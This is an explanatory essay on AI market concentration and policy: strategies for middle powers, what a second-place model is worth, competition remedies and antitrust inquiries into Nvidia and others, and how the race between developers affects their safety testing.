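Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four choices for countries that don't build frontier models but don't want to depend completely on those who do. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. They can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did by offering capital and energy in return for American data centres and models. They can share the work with other countries. Or they can hedge by mixing suppliers, as Japan does.

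Each of these strategies has drawbacks. A country that specialises may find that technology has moved on. One that aligns depends on its partner remaining willing and able to supply it, and one that hedges needs engineers who can make American, Chinese and domestic systems work together. Chatham House also warns governments to hold on to promising companies. Google bought one such company, the British laboratory DeepMind, for over $500 million in 2014, and the sale seemed at the time to be a sign of British strength in AI.

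People who favour specialising disagree about how much a chokepoint is worth. Winter-Levy thinks finding one helps in almost every future, most of all if progress is fast and the gap between frontier and cheap models is wide. Features and Targets replies that a threat to withhold supplies works only if the country can bear American retaliation, perhaps in trade or defence, and that few could. Brookings would rather countries didn't use supplies as a threat at all. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own and should work with other middle powers.

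The disagreement is partly about what the leverage is for. A small country could hardly force the United States to share its best model, but it might well persuade Washington that cutting the country off by accident, as happened in June, would harm American interests. Mutual dependence can achieve this much more modest aim without anybody making a threat.

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, and let each country build its own applications. They should concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the software as well as what it costs. Japan already has a suitable project in Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that the government selected to develop models for robots and industry. Its first major model is due around the 2028 fiscal year.

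Brookings argues that money is less of an obstacle than it seems because governments are also customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money available for gigafactories. If they promised part of that spending to suppliers from member countries, those suppliers could borrow against the orders. Krugman acknowledged in 1987 that a protected home market can sometimes help a firm win exports. But protection can also produce something like the French video service, so the promise would have to depend on whether the product works.

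Airbus and Gaia-X show how much the organisation of such a project matters. Airbus had capital, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European attempt at shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association, little money and no single party responsible for delivering a product. It went through years of meetings and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American cloud companies.

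### Profit, productivity, security and access

A strong second place is worth different amounts depending on what a country wants from it.

The second-best models usually don't bring a country's AI industry large profits. China's leading AI companies earn a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, even though their models are only months behind. A country may earn more from a part of the supply chain with fewer competitors. SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory in AI chips, earn far more from AI than South Korea's model developers. Forethought argues that most of the economic value AI adds should arise outside the United States, because most of the things AI must be combined with are elsewhere. How much of that value stays there depends on what the leading developers can charge, so countries that import AI benefit from any trailing developer that keeps prices down,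 whoever owns it.

A good second place is enough for productivity, and a country can manage without a frontier developer. Suppose the best model saves people 30% of their time on each task they use it for, and a model six months older saves 25%. A country that uses the best model in 16% of its work saves 4.8% of its working time, while one that uses the older model in 40% saves 10%. Actual use varies about this much. A Microsoft study cited by CFR ranked the United States 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, only 7% used AI significantly, and the main obstacle was a lack of skills.

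Leicht objects that AI will make competition so intense that small differences in capability decide which firms survive, as microseconds already do in high-speed trading. That may happen in software or finance, but it is less likely in a hospital or a cement works, where people still have to reorganise the work before they can benefit from the newest model. The calculation would change, however, if capability compounded. If the best model saved 80% of the time and the older one still saved 25%, the country that used the best model in 16% of its work would save more time overall.

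Security is different because it depends on how good the other side's models are. A second-place country can defend itself against criminals who are limited to models anyone can download, as long as its own models are at least as good. It can't count on defending itself against the leader. Suppose the leader's model can find a certain kind of software flaw in January, but the follower's can't until July. For six months, the leader's spies could exploit flaws that the follower's engineers can't detect. The hacking tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed how much difference a gap of a few months can make.

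This problem is less severe for the leader's allies. If they keep access to the best models, they can use them to repair their systems before others catch up. Most would be safer with reliable early access to the leader's model than with a national model several months behind, if they had to choose.

A country's own model, even a mediocre one, helps most as protection against being cut off. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three dangers. A supplier may raise its prices, which a country can guard against by staying able to switch. It may ration supply when computing power is short, which calls for contracts with several providers in different places. Or its government may stop the supply altogether. Only this last danger requires a model the country can run itself. Forethought also suggests making a cut-off less likely, for instance by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed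 access, or by using so much AI that cutting the country off would lose the developers a lot of money.

A country also has to own the computers that run its models. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's chips, so America could stop Japan from expanding or replacing them. It would be much harder to stop Japan from using chips it already has, which should run for years. A ministry that runs a domestic model on an American cloud service would not have those years, because the provider could turn off the computers on the same day as the foreign models.

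## What the answer means for concentration among a few developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), a study by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Governments have several tools for dealing with such a market, but a tool that reduces one cause of concentration can make another worse. For example, a rule that frees locked-in customers doesn't make models cheaper to train, and may leave fewer companies able to pay for training.

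### Matching the remedy to the cause

If customers stay because leaving is difficult, governments can make leaving easier. Interoperability rules let a rival's assistant work with the same phones and apps, and portability rules let customers take their history with them. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, which summarises the French opinion, recommends both. It notes that a company can launch an agent fairly easily on somebody else's model, but then struggles to reach users when larger companies build their own agents into phones, browsers and office software.

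These rules could backfire if customers already switch easily and only the cost of research limits the number of developers. Easier switching makes customers more sensitive to price, so developers keep less of their revenue after running costs. By the rough estimate for late 2026, the market could pay for three frontier developers if they kept half, but only one if they kept 22%.

The usual remedy for a data feedback loop is data sharing, where a regulator makes the leader give rivals some of its usage records, as Google now has to do in search. The French authority thinks companies with many linked services have usage data that competitors can't reasonably replicate, though it considers access to good data less of a barrier for specialised agents. If the loop is weak, as it seems to be for general chat, a sharing rule would spread people's conversations among more companies and barely improve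 rivals' models. The rule could also keep prices higher, as in Hagiu and Wright's model.

Controls on mergers and partnerships suit a market in which rivals depend on a scarce input. A chip supplier that bought a model developer might serve other developers last or charge them more. Regulators can block such a purchase or require the supplier to treat all developers alike. But if developers can easily get the input elsewhere, blocking a deal may only take money away from a challenger. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, which later overtook OpenAI among American businesses. Blocking those investments to prevent concentration might have left OpenAI with a weaker rival.

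If one developer can serve the market much more cheaply than two, a government may accept the monopoly and limit its prices, as American regulators did with the telephone. It could also require the developer to supply every customer on equal terms. A price cap is hard to set in AI, because the cost of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year. A cap set too low could create a monopoly where none existed, by leaving only enough revenue to pay for one developer's research.

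None of these tools works well against a developer whose lead in capability keeps growing. Competition authorities mostly look at prices and sales, but such a developer might not sell access to its best model and might use it only for its own research. Governments would have to oversee the developer directly, for instance by testing its unreleased models, requiring it to report how much of its research AI does, and gaining the power to delay a training run. If capability doesn't compound, this oversight adds a fixed cost that burdens followers most. An annual review costing $100 million would add 0.3% to the $30 billion a year that staying at the frontier seems to cost, but it would equal almost half of Z.ai's yearly spending on research computing in 2024–25. Governments could avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers.

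In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study a developer that supplies two competing application companies, each of which pays to adapt the developer's model with its own data. Policies that strengthen price competition between the two, such as clearer price labels, reduce what customers pay. But each company then earns less from having a better product, so it spends less on adapting the model. Customers gain overall only when computing power or data preparation is expensive, whereas subsidies for computing power help them only when those costs are low. As computing gets cheaper, a price policy may therefore stop helping customers just as a subsidy starts to. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as bans on exaggerated claims, always helped customers in this model.

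### What a monopoly would do to businesses and workers

A government that regulates AI prices has to watch more than one price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) consider a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge businesses a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for using AI at all. It typically charges as much as it can without driving businesses back to their old methods.

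Suppose a business can make a product for 100 without AI, or for 70 with AI at a competitive price, and loses about 3% of its sales for every 1% it adds to its own price. A monopolist selling the AI can set a usage fee that raises the cost of making the product with AI from 70 to 100, so customers get none of the saving. If the government caps the usage fee so that the product costs 80 to make, the monopolist can add an access fee equal to 56% of the business's other fixed costs. The market can then support 36% fewer businesses, and customers' loss of choice exactly cancels the benefit of lower prices. The government would have to cap both fees to leave customers better off.

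In this model, AI can hurt the workers it displaces in two ways. Their wages fall when businesses adopt cheap AI and the workers have to crowd into other jobs. A somewhat higher fee for AI also makes goods more expensive without bringing the old jobs back, even though a higher price for a machine normally helps the workers it competes with. This happens because each business either adopts AI fully or not at all. The money from the higher fee goes abroad.

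The AI market in late 2026 is far from a monopoly, because no country has to buy from a single supplier. Athey and Scott Morton note that open models and fast followers could restrain a leader's prices. A leader could get around a regulator's cap on one fee by raising another, but it can't escape a cheaper rival that way, because businesses compare the total bill. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that limiting profits too strictly might discourage investment in frontier AI.

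### Choosing a policy before the market settles

Mozilla senior fellow Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that governments should prepare for several kinds of market because nobody knows which one will emerge. Gahntz builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Money needed to compete | Who gains most |
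|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Little | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The largest technology companies and leading developers |

Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four scenarios, but only Big AI would justify investors' valuations of the leading developers. The market in late 2026 looks like a mixture of Brent Crude AI and Big AI, since frontier models are interchangeable for everyday work but not for the hardest tasks.

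Gahntz recommends policies that would help in most of the scenarios, including interoperability, easier switching between cloud providers, public purchasing that supports alternatives, and conditions on public AI spending. The cloud rules are probably the safest of these, since concentration among computing suppliers is a risk in every scenario. But the two questions don't distinguish a Big AI market where a rich rival can catch up from one where the leader's capability compounds. Governments would need to know which one they faced before deciding how closely to oversee the leader.

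### Whether to act early

Competition authorities began examining generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its first report on the subject in September 2023, and by April 2024 it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. France's competition authority published an opinion on generative AI in June 2024. In July, the European Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a joint statement about control of scarce inputs, technology companies extending their existing power into AI, and partnerships that could weaken competition.

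The Commission followed with a policy brief in September. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies some rights of control and required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services.

The authorities moved quickly because they felt they had acted too late before. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi report that many officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that made Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft dominant. They argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it, because cases take years and fines don't restore competition.

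Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares this approach to police in a film arresting people for crimes they haven't yet committed. Barnett, a law professor, sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and computers and developers supply expertise. Developers usually work with several cloud companies, so no single cloud company can easily shut out its rivals. Barnett adds that leading digital companies often fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did.

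Other critics, including the Mercatus Center and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), doubt that data is much of a barrier. ICLE researchers argued in 2024 that if data were decisive, Google or Meta would have led generative AI instead of OpenAI. ICLE also sent comments to the French authority about assistants that companies build into their existing services.

Experience with the partnerships so far mostly supports Barnett. The CMA examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and by March 2025 it had let all three stand. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic has since intensified. Barnett's history of fallen leaders is less convincing. It includes Facebook, which 71% of American teenagers used in 2014–15 and only 32% in 2022. But in the same survey, use of Instagram, which has the same owner, rose from 52% to 62%.

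The right time to act also depends on how easily a government can undo its decision. It can repeal a portability rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and companies can propose a blocked merger again. Separating two companies after they have combined their staff and products is much harder. Authorities therefore have good reason to examine mergers early, even if they wait for clearer evidence before capping prices.

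### Where the inquiries stand

As of early December 2026, several of the main inquiries concern Nvidia. In September the company agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The inquiry matters for competition from second place because many developers behind the leader use Hugging Face to distribute their models.

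The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct since the Biden administration. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, in a $20 billion deal and hired its top executives. Stan reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law.

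The European Union may not have the power to review the Hugging Face purchase. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, explains that the EU normally examines a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million. In 2024 the Commission reviewed and approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that also fell short of the threshold. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review that deal, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December. If Nvidia wins, many AI deals could escape EU review, since start-ups often develop valuable technology long before they have large sales.

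Bologa also describes a reported FTC investigation into Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and now competes with some of them in data-centre chips. In Britain, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the CMA to set rules for how Microsoft treats its rivals there. The consultation on the proposal has closed.

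France has its own investigation of Nvidia. In a July opinion on agents, its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, did not accuse any company and recommended using existing law and non-binding guidance before writing new rules. The authority's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a meeting it co-hosted in Paris on 4 December.

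In these inquiries, regulators are concentrating on chips, software and distribution, where a few companies could keep their power even if models became cheap and interchangeable. None of the inquiries is about what OpenAI or Anthropic charges for its models.

### Power that low prices don't remove

Two or three good rivals can be enough to keep prices low, because each knows that its customers can switch. But competition among them may do little to limit the power that so few companies hold over access, politics and security.

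Buying from several AI developers does less to protect a country's access if they all answer to the same government. If a country buys from four developers, each with a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is 0.01%. If all four have to obey the same government, a single order can stop them all, and the chance could be as high as 10%. The American restrictions of June 2026 affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. Four American developers can therefore compete on price and still all cut off supply at once in a crisis. Athey and Scott Morton also raise the possibility that a hostile trading partner could gain control of a dominant supplier and use it to weaken other countries' industries.

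Even free AI agents can also influence what people buy. The French authority estimates that less than 5% of online shops' traffic comes directly from AI agents, and thinks this could reach 20 to 25% by 2030. Someone who asks an agent for walking boots may see three suggestions, whereas a search page might show dozens. The agent's developer decides how it picks those three, and may favour shops that pay. Competition protects people only weakly against this because they notice a higher price more easily than a missing shop.

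Political influence doesn't require high prices either. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership of AI, even by domestic companies, could increase the owners' political power and make them harder to tax. Companies can undercut one another and still lobby together against a tax. They sometimes disagree, as Anthropic and Microsoft have over export rules. But a government that depends on the same three or four companies for defence and public services may find it hard to refuse them when they agree.

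Having more rival developers raises the risk that a model is stolen, but it can also improve defenses against hacking. If each developer has an independent 10% chance a year of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 10% with one developer and 34% with four. If only one developer had a model that could break into most computers, it could use that model with little resistance. If several developers had equally strong models, their customers could use them to find and fix many of the same flaws.

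### Competition and careful development

Competition can make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

The pressure to cut corners on safety depends heavily on what second place is worth. Suppose two equally good developers share a market worth 100, and each can delay its next model by three months for extra testing. The extra testing lowers the chance that a model causes a serious accident from 10% to 2%. An accident costs the developer responsible 200. If both do the extra testing, each earns 50 minus an expected accident cost of 4, or 46.

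Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100, which they split evenly if they release at the same time, and a developer that skips testing loses 20. If the first to release takes the whole market, a developer that skips testing while its rival tests earns 80, compared with 50 if both test. Both therefore skip it, and each earns only 30. If the first to release wins just 60% of the market, skipping while the rival tests earns 40, so both do better to test. With these numbers, testing stops being worthwhile once the first to release can expect more than 70% of the market.

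Developers should therefore feel less pressure to compromise on safety in a market with close substitutes and weak network effects than in one that tips to a single winner. A compounding lead would restore that pressure, because being first would then be worth far more than the customers it brought in. The example also leaves out harm to everyone else, which developers may ignore however the market is divided.

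Europe's top antitrust official, by contrast, argues that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. There are good reasons to think so. Customers can leave a careless developer only if another is nearly as good, and a fault in one model does less damage when fewer people depend on it. A monopolist would have more time to test its models, but it would also have less to lose by not testing them.

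Developers could also agree to test for longer, but an agreement between rivals to delay their products looks much like a cartel. Law360 reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 avoided this difficulty because the company acted alone, though its rivals were free to carry on. A government could instead require the same tests of every developer, so that none lost customers by being careful. The requirement would not cover foreign developers unless their governments did the same.
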